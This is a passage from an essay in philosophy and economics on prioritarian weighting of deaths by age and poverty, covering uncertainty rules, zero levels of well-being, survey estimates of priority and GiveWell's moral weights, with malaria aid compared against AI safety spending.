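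On McMahan's view, a young baby's death may count for very little, which many people will find as hard to accept as an unlimited weight. The view also fits poorly with a concern for how whole lives go, because a life that ends after two weeks has gone badly compared with almost any other, however weakly the baby was connected to its future. The credit therefore seems a better solution for a prioritarian who cares about whole lives, though McMahan's view is a reason to doubt that whole lives are all that matters.

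### Whole lives or moments?

The extra weight on children comes from judging how well off people are over their whole lives. Adler and colleagues take this approach and cite an earlier book by Adler for the ethical case for it.

One argument for judging how badly off people are over their whole lives is that later gains can compensate them for present hardship. A medical student living on very little may be worse off this year than a labourer with a modest, steady wage, but if the student will soon be rich, few people would say she has the stronger claim to help. Looking only at this year would also ignore the difference between someone who has just become poor and someone who has always been poor.

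The case for judging how well off people are at a given moment is strongest when they are suffering. An old woman in severe pain needs relief just as urgently even if she had a happy youth. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie has defended giving weight to how people fare at particular times as well as over their whole lives.

This is harder to apply to death, because the dead are not badly off at any later moment. One method applies g to each year of life separately and adds up the results. A poor person's lost years would have contained less well-being than a rich person's, so if both lose the same number of years, the poor person's death counts for less, however sharply g flattens.

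Alternatively, we could weight each person's loss by how badly off they are at the time. With the Atkinson weights, the break-even γ is still 1 for rich and poor people of the same age who would live equally long. But the extra priority for children disappears. If a poor child of 2 and a poor adult of 30 are equally well off at the time, the child's death counts for 1.8 times as much as the adult's at every γ.

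That proviso is a problem because a child in the last stages of malaria is extremely badly off, while a healthy child who gets a bed net is not. The net may prevent the same death that treatment would, yet its value would depend on whether we assess the child today or on the day they fall ill. Whole lives are therefore the better basis for valuing deaths, even for someone who gives separate priority to people who are in pain or hungry now.

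## Does it matter that the deaths are uncertain and would come all at once?

Uncertainty can greatly change how much a child's death counts, but it has little effect on the comparison between rich and poor people of the same age. Under ex post and ex ante prioritarianism, it does not matter whether people would die together or separately if each person's risk is the same. Under a third rule, a death in a shared catastrophe counts for less than a separate death from malaria.

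The examples so far mostly compared a life cut short with one that continued, as if we knew which would happen. But people who pay for bed nets or AI safety research only change the chances of each outcome.

### Three rules for uncertainty

Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two people, Carlie or Dave, has a lifetime well-being of 80 and which has 20. The alternative is 50 each for certain. Let g be the square root, which is equivalent to the Atkinson curve with γ = 0.5.

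Ex post prioritarians first value each possible outcome. The total is √80 + √20, or 13.4, whichever way the coin falls, so the expected total is also 13.4. Two lives at 50 give a total of 14.1, so the certain option is better.

Ex ante prioritarians start with each person's prospects. Carlie and Dave each have an expected well-being of 50 under the coin toss. The total is therefore 2 × √50, or 14.1, so the two options are equally good.

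The third rule is the expected equally distributed equivalent (EDE) rule, which the economist Marc Fleurbaey analysed in 2010. For each possible outcome, it finds the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it. A life at 80 and a life at 20 are together as good as two lives at 45, because 2 × √45 is also 13.4. The rule then takes the expected value of these levels, which is 45 for the coin toss and 50 for the certain option.

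All three rules rank outcomes in the same way when there is no uncertainty.

### What each rule gives up

Now suppose the certain option gives each person only 46. Carlie and Dave both have better prospects with the coin toss, since each can expect 50, so ex ante prioritarians choose it. But they also believe that two lives at 46 are better than one at 80 and one at 20, so they have chosen an option they know will turn out worse however the coin lands.

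Ex post prioritarians and anyone using the EDE rule choose 46 each. This avoids that problem but gives both people worse prospects.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the rules on several requirements, including these three:

| Requirement | Ex post | Ex ante | EDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility reasoning: give each outcome a value that matches how good it is, then choose the highest expected value | Yes | No | Yes |
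| Respect for everyone's own prospects: if an option has better prospects for everyone, it is better | No | Yes | Only if everyone has the same well-being in each outcome |
| Independence from unaffected people: ignore anyone whose well-being the choice can't change | Yes | Yes | No |

Independence makes decisions manageable. Without it, a funder choosing between two health programmes might need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

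Utilitarians think the table supports their view, because the unweighted sum meets all three requirements. The Stanford entry replies that any view on which sharing the same total more equally is better faces a similar conflict. Utilitarians avoid it only because they don't care how well-being is distributed.

The conflict also depends on the assumption that a prospect's value for a person equals their expected well-being. If caution about risk is in Carlie's own interest, a guaranteed well-being of 50 may be better for her than an even chance of 80 or 20. If the right amount of caution matches the curve g, ex post prioritarianism meets all three requirements. Such a match would be a remarkable coincidence, unless the case for prioritarianism itself rests on caution about risk.

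### Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection

In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) criticise prioritarians for treating one person's possible futures like the lives of different people. The Stanford entry illustrates the objection with Anandi, a patient who is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment and must choose a treatment before she knows which.

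| Treatment | Well-being if severe | Well-being if slight | Expected well-being | Expected square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.32 |
| For the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.29 |

Ex post prioritarians treat the severe impairment, although Anandi can expect more well-being from the other treatment and nobody else is involved. In a second case, the numbers are the same as in Anandi's, but Bernard will certainly have the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think Bernard has a stronger claim to help than Chimwala because he is worse off. But under the ex post rule, the reason for helping Bernard is the same as the reason for treating Anandi's severe impairment, so the rule doesn't account for Bernard and Chimwala's competing claims.

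The same problem can arise with risks of death. Suppose a programme could cut a 2-year-old's risk of dying now by 1 in 1,000, or the same child's risk of dying at 30 by 3 in 1,000. If the child would otherwise live to 65, the first option adds 0.063 expected years of life and the second adds 0.105. At γ = 1, ex post prioritarians value the first at 0.0035 and the second at 0.0023, so they choose the option that gives the child fewer expected years.

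One reply is to use prioritarianism only when people's interests conflict, and otherwise to do whatever is best for the person's own prospects. Another is to accept the ex post answer. If a boy might have a good or a bad future, helping him in the bad one may be morally more urgent, even though both futures would be his. *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) argues that prioritarianism is a plausible response to the fact that people are separate. Prioritarianism may neglect the unity of a single person's life, but that is not a straightforward objection to a view about how to distribute benefits between people.

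Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, gives a more direct reply. One of two strangers, Tom and Ted, is very badly off, at level 10, and the other is very well off, at level 80, but we don't know which is which. We can raise either the badly off person to 20 or the well-off person to 91. Helping the well-off person gives each man slightly better prospects, an expected level of 50.5 instead of 50. Parfit still thinks we should help the badly off person. It makes no difference that we don't know which man he is, since we know that he exists and that he would lose out if we helped the other.

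According to Parfit, Otsuka agrees about this case. But Tom's prospects would be the same if Ted weren't involved. Parfit asks why Tom, if he turns out to be badly off, could fairly complain that we didn't help him in the case with two people but not when he is the only one at risk. Parfit gives the same answer when Tom and Ted will either both be badly off or both be well off.

Distributing bed nets is like the case in which Tom and Ted have different fates, because some children will die of malaria and others won't. Extinction is closer to the case in which they share a fate. Parfit's reply is a good reason to treat the two cases alike, although the intuition about Anandi is still strong. Even in an extinction, some people would die at 2 and others at 80, so their lives would not be equally bad.

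### How the rule changes the weight of a child's death

Suppose someone of age a has a small risk of dying now and will otherwise live to age L. At γ = 1, the ex post value of reducing that risk is the size of the reduction times ln(L/a), the value of averting the death.

At γ = 1, the ex ante value is instead about (L − a)/L, the fraction of a full life that the person would lose. With u units of well-being a year, the person gains u(L − a) units by surviving. Each unit has a weight of about 1/(uL), because their expected lifetime well-being is close to uL, and the value is the gain multiplied by this weight.

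The table gives both values for poor people who would otherwise live to 65, using illustrative arithmetic.

| Age at death | Ex post, ln(L/a) | Ex ante, (L − a)/L |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | No limit | 1.00 |
| One month | 6.66 | 1.00 |
| Two years | 3.48 | 0.97 |
| 30 years | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 60 years | 0.08 | 0.08 |

So the ex ante rule removes nearly all the extra priority for children, not just the unlimited weight on newborns. Similarly, in Hammitt and Treich's simulation, the ex ante values for Americans on the median income at γ = 1 and γ = 2 fall with age in almost the same way as the unweighted values.

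The choice between the ex ante and ex post rules matters much less when comparing rich and poor people. In the earlier example of two 25-year-olds, where the poor person would live to 65 and the rich person to 75, the break-even γ is about 1.1 under the ex ante rule and 1.2 under the ex post rule.

### People already in danger

The ex ante weight rises if someone already has a high risk of dying, because their expected lifetime well-being is lower. If p is their chance of surviving, the ex ante value of a small cut in risk at γ = 1 is

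(L − a) / [pL + (1 − p)a].

For a 2-year-old who will live to 65 if they survive the present danger, this gives the following illustrative values:

| Chance of surviving now | Ex post | Ex ante |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain | 3.48 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 3.48 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 3.48 | 1.88 |
| 10% | 3.48 | 7.59 |
| Almost none | 3.48 | 31.5 |

Each percentage point of risk removed has the same value under the ex post rule, but under the ex ante rule a point is worth most when the person is nearly certain to die. Taking someone from certain death to certain survival is worth 3.48 under both rules.

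In their study of the social value of reducing mortality risk, Adler and colleagues connect this to the common preference for saving "identified" victims, people who will almost certainly die without help. Ex ante prioritarianism supports that preference, while ex post prioritarianism and the unweighted sum don't. The VSL also rises with a person's existing risk, but for a different reason. Money is less useful to someone who will probably die anyway, so they will give up more of it for a better chance of survival.

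The ex ante rule therefore favours treating a child seriously ill with malaria over giving a healthy child a bed net, even if both reduce the risk of death by the same amount. If the ill child has a 50% chance of surviving and the healthy child is nearly certain to survive, the treatment counts for about twice as much as the net.

The risk of an AI catastrophe that threatens everyone would also raise everyone's ex ante weight. As an illustration, a 10% risk of dying soon in a catastrophe raises the weight on a unit of well-being at γ = 1 by about 11% for the 2-year-old and 6% for a 30-year-old. This weight applies to malaria prevention as well as to AI safety. But a child saved from malaria might then die in the catastrophe, so a bed net adds 10% fewer expected years. For the 2-year-old, the higher weight almost exactly offsets this reduction.

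### Ten people who may die together

Suppose ten people each have a 10% risk of dying early. In one case, exactly one of them will die early, chosen at random. In the other, there is a 10% chance that all ten will die early and a 90% chance that none will. The expected number of early deaths is one in both cases. A full life scores 100, a life cut short scores 25, and g is the square root.

With one certain death, the ex post total is nine tens plus one five, or 95. With the shared risk, the total is 100 if everyone lives and 50 if everyone dies, so the expected total is also 95. Under the ex ante rule, everyone has an expected well-being of 92.5 in both cases, so both totals are ten times the square root of 92.5, or about 96.2.

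The EDE rule gives a different result. If one of ten people dies early, the average of g falls to 9.5, so the outcome is as good as everyone having 9.5 squared, or 90.25. With the shared risk, everyone has 100 if they all live and 25 if they all die, so the expected level is 92.5.

| Rule | One person certainly dies | 10% chance that all ten die |
|---|---|---|
| Ex post | 95 | 95 |
| Ex ante | 96.2 | 96.2 |
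| EDE | 90.25 | 92.5 |

The EDE rule ranks the shared risk as better because it leaves nobody worse off than the others. Under this rule, even a 13% chance of killing all ten people would be no worse than one certain death, though the expected number of deaths would be 1.3 instead of 1.

In a very large population with the same scores, a separate death counts for about a third more than an expected death in a catastrophe that kills everyone. At γ = 1 it counts for about 1.8 times as much, and at γ = 2 four times as much (illustrative arithmetic). This would give a funder using the EDE rule a further reason to favour bed nets over AI safety.

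But the result depends on people the choice doesn't affect. Suppose the shared risk is 11%. For the ten people alone, the EDE rule favours the shared risk over one certain death. If we include another 990 people who will live full lives either way, the rule favours the certain death instead. The people we include may be strangers on another continent or people who died long ago. If we count everyone who has ever lived, even extinction would affect only a minority, and most of the preference for shared deaths would disappear.

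### Are catastrophes worse than separate deaths?

Many people have the opposite intuition, that a disaster killing many people at once is worse than the same number of separate deaths. In 1980, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney formally defined this catastrophe aversion as preferring a higher chance of fewer deaths to a lower chance of more deaths when the expected number is the same. In the example with ten people, a catastrophe-averse person would choose the one certain death.

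Adler and colleagues show that cost-benefit analysis, the unweighted sum, the ex post rule and the ex ante rule do not give this answer. All four treat the two cases as equally good when everyone has the same wealth and the same risk.

The ex ante rule can favour a greater chance of catastrophe when people's risks are independent. Suppose two of the ten people each have a 50% risk of dying and the others have none. The expected number of deaths is one, and at most two people can die. If each of the ten has an independent 10% risk instead, the expected number of deaths is the same, but all ten could die. The ex ante rule scores the second arrangement higher, by 96.2 to 95.8, because everyone bears the same risk. The ex post rule scores both at 95.

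To make catastrophes count for more, we can apply another flattening curve to each outcome's total before taking the expected value. If this curve is also a square root, the one certain death scores 9.75 and the shared risk scores 9.71, so the shared risk is worse. The EDE rule uses a curve that bends the other way, which is why it favours shared deaths.

Either curve makes the value of saving someone depend on what happens to other people. In an example from Adler and colleagues that uses a flattening curve, saving a man called Joe is worth about 1.6 times as much if two other people die in the same event as if they survive. Under the EDE rule, saving one of the ten people is worth 9.75 if the other nine live but only 5.25 if they die. Both results fit badly with Parfit's idea that a benefit matters because of the person's own level, regardless of how well off others are.

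Catastrophe aversion does not have much public support either. Hammitt and Treich describe a review that found more evidence against it than for it, perhaps because people care more about sharing risks fairly. They also cite the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that a family may prefer to fly together, even though this raises the chance that they will all die, because separate flights make it more likely that someone will be left to grieve. That grief is a harm, but it should be counted as part of the survivors' well-being.

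### The same rule for bed nets and AI safety

We can easily use different rules for malaria and an AI catastrophe without noticing. Malaria deaths happen every year, so we naturally picture a child who has died at 2 and value the whole loss ex post. An AI catastrophe may never happen, so we think of a small risk to people who will probably live long lives, and value that risk ex ante. Only because the rules differ, a 2-year-old's death from malaria then counts for 3.6 times as much as the same child's death in an AI catastrophe at γ = 1, and 32.5 times as much at γ = 2 (illustrative arithmetic).

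Spending on bed nets and spending on AI safety both reduce risks to people nobody can identify in advance. A charity that hands out nets doesn't know which children would otherwise have died, and people working on AI safety don't know whether anyone would have died without their work. The same rule should therefore apply to both.

The ex post rule seems the better choice. Suppose a bed-net programme cuts the risk of death for each of a million 2-year-olds by 1 in 1,000. We can be confident that it will save about 1,000 children who would otherwise have died at age 2. At γ = 1, the ex post value of saving them is about 3,480. The ex ante value is about 970, because the ex ante rule gives them the weight of children who can expect to reach 65.

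This reasoning still holds when the catastrophe is uncertain. Parfit points out that if it is right to choose an act that would certainly save ten people over one that would certainly save five, it is still right when there is only a 50% chance that either act would save anyone. The ex post rule needs a remedy for the unlimited weight it gives to deaths at birth, such as the fixed credit added to everyone's lifetime well-being, and that credit has to be the same for deaths from malaria and from AI.

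## How badly off are the global poor, and how much priority should they get?

Judging by life-satisfaction surveys, a year in one of the world's poorest countries has about a tenth to two fifths as much well-being as a year in a rich one. Most of that range comes from disagreement about what level of life satisfaction counts as zero well-being, and some estimates put the year in the poor country below zero. Evidence on the priority parameter γ is just as divided. Surveys of the British public imply values from about 0.5 to more than 3, on both sides of the dividing line at 1.

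### Income or life satisfaction?

In 2019, the research organisation IDinsight surveyed 1,820 people from poor households in Ghana and Kenya. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that they lived on an average of about $750 a year, or $2 a day, after adjusting for local prices. Someone on $50,000 a year has about 67 times as much.

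Few people would conclude that the richer person is 67 times better off. Hammitt and Treich describe an American simulation that uses a logarithmic curve, with the zero level set at a subsistence income of $1,000. On that curve, a year on $50,000 is worth 3.9 units and a year on $750 is worth −0.3, which would mean that the average person in the survey has a life not worth living. More likely, $1,000 is too high a zero level for people who already live on less. If we lower it to $300, the poor person has 0.9 units a year and the rich person has 5.1.

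Life satisfaction surveys don't require a guess at subsistence income. The World Happiness Report uses polls in which people place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst life they can imagine for themselves, to 10, the best. In the 2026 edition, Finland came first with 7.76 and Afghanistan last with 1.45, according to Particle.news' *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026). Mappr gives 3.25 for Sierra Leone, the next lowest. These are national averages for 2023 to 2025, so the poorest people in Sierra Leone are probably below 3.25.

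The table uses illustrative arithmetic to show how much the gap depends on the measure. In the income rows, the poor person has the average consumption in IDinsight's survey and the rich person has $50,000 a year. In the ladder rows, the poor person has Sierra Leone's average score and the rich person has Finland's.

| Measure of a year's well-being | Poor | Rich | Rich ÷ poor |
|---|---|---|---|
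| Money | $750 | $50,000 | 67 |
| Logarithm of income, zero at $1,000 | −0.3 | 3.9 | No meaningful ratio |
| Logarithm of income, zero at $300 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Ladder, zero at 0 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 2.4 |
| Ladder, zero at 2 | 1.3 | 5.8 | 4.6 |

Who is badly off also depends on which of the two kinds of measure we use. DW's *Finland tops happiness index* (2026) lists Costa Rica fourth in the 2026 rankings, ahead of Norway, which is far richer. Botswana is in the bottom five along with Malawi, although its average income is several times Malawi's.

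The choice of measure depends on a theory of well-being as well as on data. Adler divides these theories into those based on experiences, satisfied preferences and objective goods, and notes that prioritarianism works with any theory that allows comparisons between people. Income-based measures rest on the assumption that people use money to get what they want, so they suit preference theories. Happiness surveys fit better with theories about experience. For the global poor, the ladder has the advantage of including illness, fear and the company of family, which income misses.

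One weakness of the ladder is that a ratio such as 2.4 assumes every step is the same size. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) found experimentally that people depart only mildly from using such scales in equal steps. But when it re-estimated more than 40,000 results from over 80 economics papers, even these mild departures made estimates of the relative size of effects unreliable, though they rarely changed whether an effect was positive or negative. We can therefore be confident that life in Sierra Leone is worse on average than life in Finland, but much less confident about how many times worse.

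### Where is the zero level?

Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute collected the existing estimates of where the zero level falls on a scale from 0 to 10 in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026). The table shows all eight.

| What people had to judge | Zero level | People asked |
|---|---|---|
| When life becomes worse than dying | 0.56 | 70, Ghana and Kenya |
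| When life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79, UK |
| How many years of life to trade for better ones | 2.00 | 75, UK |
| Policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| When they would prefer being alive to being dead | 2.49 | 35, probably UK |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| Where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | 5.30 | 128, UK |
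| The least acceptable level for living an extra year | 6.05 | 101, probably UK |

The average across the studies is 2.82, though several are unpublished and most are small. Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the questions, because people give higher numbers when asked about a neutral level of well-being than when asked about death or whether life is worth living.

Dupret and Plant illustrate how much the choice of zero level matters with a person who would live another 30 years at a life satisfaction of 7 out of 10. Saving that person is worth 60 points if the zero level is 5 and 150 points if it is 2. They see no fully satisfactory choice. A zero level of 5 has a clear rationale, since someone in the middle of the scale is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, but it implies that extending the lives of the many people worldwide who score below 5 is bad. If the zero level is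 0, even a life of constant agony can't be bad for the person living it. A level in between avoids both problems but is hard to justify in principle.

One way to reconcile the answers is to suppose that people are thinking about happiness when they say where life stops being worth living. Someone who rates their life at 2 may still have about as many good moments as bad ones. Dupret and Plant suggest that if well-being consists in people's own judgement of their lives, it may be up to them to say where the zero level is.

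The next table shows how the zero level changes the weight of a death. It compares two people who have the average scores of Sierra Leone and Finland throughout their lives, die at the same age and would otherwise have lived equally long. The illustrative figures are the poor person's weight divided by the rich person's.

| Zero level | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 1 | 2.7 |
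| 2.00 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 2.82 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 1 | 11.5 |
| 5.30 | Below zero | No value | No value | No meaningful value |

A higher zero level makes the poor person's death count for less under the unweighted sum and for more at γ = 2. Both effects become extreme as the poor person's yearly well-being approaches zero. Any single ratio between poor and rich deaths therefore depends on a choice of zero level, even if that choice is unstated.

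### What if some lives are below zero?

Afghanistan's average of 1.45 is below six of the eight estimates. On those six, if people there could expect nothing better, the unweighted sum would count each extra year of life as a loss. It would then imply that preventing malaria deaths there makes things worse and that an AI catastrophe would benefit its Afghan victims.

Priority to the worse off makes this conclusion more extreme, because when two people face the same bad years, it counts the worse-off person's death as the greater benefit. Suppose a 25-year-old has a lifetime well-being of 100 so far and can expect 40 more years at −1, which would reduce the total to 60. At γ = 1, the supposed gain from dying now is ln(100/60), or 0.51. For someone who has 200 so far and faces the same bad years, it is only 0.22.

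The Atkinson formula also fails if a person's lifetime total is negative. At γ = 1 it requires the logarithm of a negative number, which doesn't exist as a real number. At γ = 2 the formula is −1/w, so a life at −10 scores 0.1 and a life at 100 scores −0.01. This ranks the miserable life higher, and a spreadsheet would not report an error. Adding a fixed credit to everyone's lifetime total, the remedy suggested earlier for newborn deaths, can make the formula work again by bringing the total above zero. But it can't turn a supposed benefit into a loss, because the credit is the same whether the person lives or dies.

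There are good reasons to doubt that many poor people's lives are below zero. A low score during a war or famine is a poor guide to the next 40 years, which are the years a death takes away. The only estimate of the zero point from people in poor African countries is also the lowest, at 0.56, and would put even the Afghan average above zero. That estimate rests on 70 people, and a question about what is worse than dying may partly measure the fear of dying. Still, it is safer to assume that people who want to go on living have lives worth living than to conclude otherwise from a British survey.

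### What do surveys show about γ?

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, surveyed 2,068 British adults through the polling company YouGov in August 2025 to measure how much priority people think the worse off should get. They set the value of raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 3 at 100 and asked how valuable each higher step was. The median answer was 83 for the step from 3 to 4, 69 for the step from 6 to 7 and 49 for the step from 9 to 10. The curve that fits these answers best has a γ of 0.48, which makes social welfare roughly the sum of the square roots of people's life satisfaction.

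The task was hard. About a fifth of respondents said it made no sense to them, and their answers implied a γ of about zero. The answers of those who said it made complete sense implied a γ of 0.61. γ was 0.14 among respondents who rated their own lives at 10, compared with about 0.5 among those who rated theirs at 7 or below. But every group Layard and Oparina report has a γ below 1, the value at which a poor person's death starts to count as much as a rich person's.

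Their estimate also puts the zero level at the bottom of the scale. If the zero level is 2, a γ of about 0.27 is enough to explain the median answers for the steps from 3 to 4 and from 9 to 10 (illustrative arithmetic), because raising the zero level increases the proportional gap between people at 3 and 9. The 0.48 from this survey therefore can't be combined with a zero level from another survey. The question was also about small improvements in people's present lives, not whole lives cut short.

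A different method gives a much higher γ. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked 300 people in Britain to choose between gambles over life situations, ranging from a fulfilling career with close friends to illness and loneliness. In choices about society, participants didn't know which position they would have. Layard and Oparina compare the results with their own. If raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 4 is worth 100, Cooper and colleagues' participants valued a rise from 8 to 10 at between 2 and 13, depending on how the answers are combined. In the YouGov survey, the figure is above 50. On an Atkinson curve with its zero at a life satisfaction of 0, the gambles imply a γ between about 1.8 and 3.3 (illustrative arithmetic).

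Fear of ending up in the worst position oneself may explain part of the difference. But Cooper and colleagues found that people were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives, so this fear is unlikely to explain all of it. Participants' views were unrelated to their politics.

Studies of income inequality show a similar split. Layard and Oparina report values between 0.1 and 0.5 when people judge transfers from a richer person to a poorer one, and from 1 to over 3 when they choose between whole societies. These values apply to income, so using them as γ would double count the diminishing benefit of extra income. If well-being is the logarithm of income, someone who adds up well-being without giving priority to the worse off will already appear to have a parameter of 1 for income.

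Applied prioritarian work also doesn't settle how much priority the worse off should get. The simulations of American mortality by Hammitt and Treich and by Adler use γ = 1 or γ = 2 to show what happens at different strengths of priority. These values provide a useful range, but the simulations aren't evidence that either value is right.

Adler describes a thought experiment that can help people choose γ. Someone well off gives up some well-being for someone worse off, but part of it is lost on the way, and the question is how much must arrive for the transfer to be an improvement. If the giver has twice the receiver's lifetime well-being and the amounts are small, the answer is 71% at γ = 0.5, 50% at γ = 1 and 25% at γ = 2 (illustrative arithmetic). All three answers seem defensible, though a γ of 3, at which an eighth would be enough, would already justify large sacrifices for small gains.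 Layard and Oparina call the choice of priority an ethical question without a scientific answer, and the surveys give little reason to disagree. A prioritarian should therefore check any conclusion about poor people's deaths at values of γ both below and above 1.

### What do poor people say about saving lives?

GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes, commissioned IDinsight's survey because it has to compare charities that save lives with charities that give people money. This comparison affects a lot of spending. GiveWell directed $397 million to health and development programmes in 2024, according to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*.

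The interviewers worked in two counties in Kenya and two districts in Ghana where poverty and child mortality were high. Only 44% of respondents could both read and write, so the interviewers first used pictures to explain small risks. They then described a new disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine or vaccine that would cut the risk by 5 or 10 in 1,000. Respondents said how much they would pay for it, in instalments over ten years if they wished. Parents answered the same question for one of their children.

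The 63% of respondents who understood the risks well enough offered an average of $393 to cut their own risk of dying by 5 in 1,000, which implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $79,000. The VSL for children under 5 was about 1.2 times as high. Redfern and colleagues point out that this is more than double what their preferred method of scaling down values from rich countries predicts. Respondents valued an extra year of life at roughly four to five times their annual consumption, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their lives aren't worth living.

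The interviewers also asked people to choose between community programmes that would save people of different ages. Their answers implied that saving a child under 5 was worth about nine times as much as saving an adult aged 19 to 40 (the adult's relative value was 0.11). The unweighted sum would give a 2-year-old less than twice the weight of a 30-year-old if both would live to 65, and reaching a ratio of nine takes a γ of about 1.4 (illustrative arithmetic). This doesn't show that respondents are prioritarians, because many spoke of what children might achieve later, which is a reason to save the young on other views too. The same calculation gives people over 40 a negative value, which suggests that the model fits the answers badly.

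In another task, people chose between saving more children and giving more households cash. By the central estimate, they valued saving one child as much as about 91 transfers of $1,000. But 38% of respondents chose to save the extra child even when the alternative was 10,000 transfers of $100 each. That share was 24% in Kenya and 52% in Ghana, which helps explain why the estimate was much lower in Kenya (14.5 transfers) than in Ghana (201), though both had very large margins of error.

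IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* combines the results into central values of $40,721 for averting a death at age 5 or over and $65,906 for averting a younger child's death. These were 1.7 and 4.9 times the median values of GiveWell's staff. GiveWell (2025) describes later changes to its moral weights, the numbers it uses to compare different benefits. One unit of moral weight is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year.

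| | Averting a child's death | Averting an adult's death |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2019, from staff | 48 | 85 |
| After the survey | 100 | 100 |
| 2025 | 84 for a newborn, 127 at ages 1 to 4, 134 at ages 5 to 9 | 86 at age 40, 12 above age 80 |

GiveWell based the later differences by age on a survey of about 70 of its largest donors. The resulting weights are quite far from prioritarianism about whole lives. A 5-year-old gets about 1.6 times the weight of a 40-year-old. If both would otherwise live to 65, the ratio would be 2.4 under the unweighted sum and 5.3 under prioritarianism with γ = 1 (illustrative arithmetic). GiveWell also gives newborns less weight than older children, whereas prioritarians would normally give newborns the most.

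GiveWell is dissatisfied with these numbers and calls its approach a work in progress. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)* (2019) reports that pilots before the main survey had shown that answers were very sensitive to the wording of the questions. In 2020, GiveWell wrote that it didn't believe the results were a credible picture of people's true preferences. IDinsight tried new methods in Kenya and India in 2025. Its *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that the Kenyan results were broadly similar to those of 2019, and that about a quarter of respondents there still said that no number of cash transfers could outweigh one more child's life. This makes it less likely that such answers come from confusion, since many people seem to reject the trade itself.

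The survey is good evidence that people in extreme poverty care a great deal about survival compared with money. It can't show how their deaths compare with deaths in rich countries, because respondents weren't asked to make that comparison.

### Should anyone's death count for less because they are poor?

Many people will object that poverty has already made these people's lives shorter and harder, and that it seems perverse to use this as a reason to care less when they die.

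The best-known dispute of this kind arose in 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was preparing its second assessment. The chapter on the social costs of climate change reviewed estimates based on the VSL, some of which valued a death in a rich country at ten or more times a death in a poor one. Campaigners and delegates from developing countries protested. The economists replied that the figures measured what people would pay for safety, not what a person is worth. They kept their approach, but the summary approved by governments stated that there was no consensus on how to value deaths or add them up across countries.

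The critics were right to object to valuing losses by ability to pay, especially as most of the emissions had come from richer countries. Measuring losses in well-being removes this bias but closes only part of the gap between rich and poor. If a score of 2 counts as zero well-being, the unweighted sum still gives a person with Sierra Leone's average score about a fifth of the weight it gives a person with Finland's.

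Disability raises the same problem. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year with an illness or disability as less. This rightly gives value to curing a disability, but it also gives less value to saving someone whose disability can't be cured, because each year they gain counts for less. John Harris, who also proposed the fair innings argument, called this double jeopardy, because people who have already been unlucky once then get lower priority for rescue. Adler and colleagues note that the American health reform law of 2010 prohibits a measure "that discounts the value of a life because of an individual's disability". They also mention the hostile reaction when the US Environmental Protection Agency used a lower value for the deaths of older people.

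Disabled people often say that others underestimate how good their lives are, and where that is true the lower weight is a mistake. Extreme poverty, by contrast, does make most people's lives worse, or there would be less reason to relieve it. The objection therefore can't rest on denying that harm.

### Raising γ

A prioritarian can reply that a γ of about 1 or more removes the problem. This reply has the advantage of explaining that poverty matters because the victims have already had less than others.

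But people may not accept that much priority in other decisions. The British median of 0.48 is too low to make the deaths count equally. At that value, if the zero level is 2, the death of the person with Sierra Leone's average score would get less than half the weight of the death of the person with Finland's. A γ of 1 or more also brings back the unlimited weight on newborn deaths, so it needs a remedy such as the fixed credit. At γ = 2, the Finn's death counts for less than a quarter as much as the Sierra Leonean's. Someone who believes that income should never affect the value of a life would object to that too. Choosing γ = 1 just to make the deaths equal would mean setting the parameter to fit a conclusion already chosen.

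### One value for every life

The other reply is to value all deaths equally, or at least all deaths at the same age, much as governments do at home when they use a single VSL. Adler and colleagues describe how American officials rejected a higher VSL for airline passengers, even though the passengers would have paid for the extra safety and benefited from it.

The equal-value rule is simple and needs neither a zero level nor a γ. It also protects poor and disabled people from having their deaths discounted because someone thinks their lives are bad. Its drawback is that it gives the worse off no priority in matters of life and death. Suppose two 25-year-olds are in danger and can expect equally good futures, but one grew up hungry and the other in comfort. Prioritarians would save the one who has had the worse life so far, but the equal-value rule gives no reason to favor either.

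The rule also conflicts with the reasons for fighting poverty. Suppose that saving Ama, who is 25, does the same amount of good whether she then lives in poverty or in comfort. Both futures are being compared with her dying now, so they must be equally good, and helping her out of poverty would be worth nothing. Anyone who thinks that helping her is worth something has to accept that saving her does more good if she will live in comfort.

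The equal-value rule therefore makes little sense as a claim about how much people lose when they die, but it works better as a rule of fairness for public bodies and large funders. They may know that one person would gain more from rescue than another and still refuse to choose between them for that reason. A prioritarian can accept this limit. But then, for people of the same age, the choice between aid and AI safety depends only on how many deaths each prevents for the same money, not on how poor the victims are.

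## How many poor people could die in an AI catastrophe, and how many could aid save?

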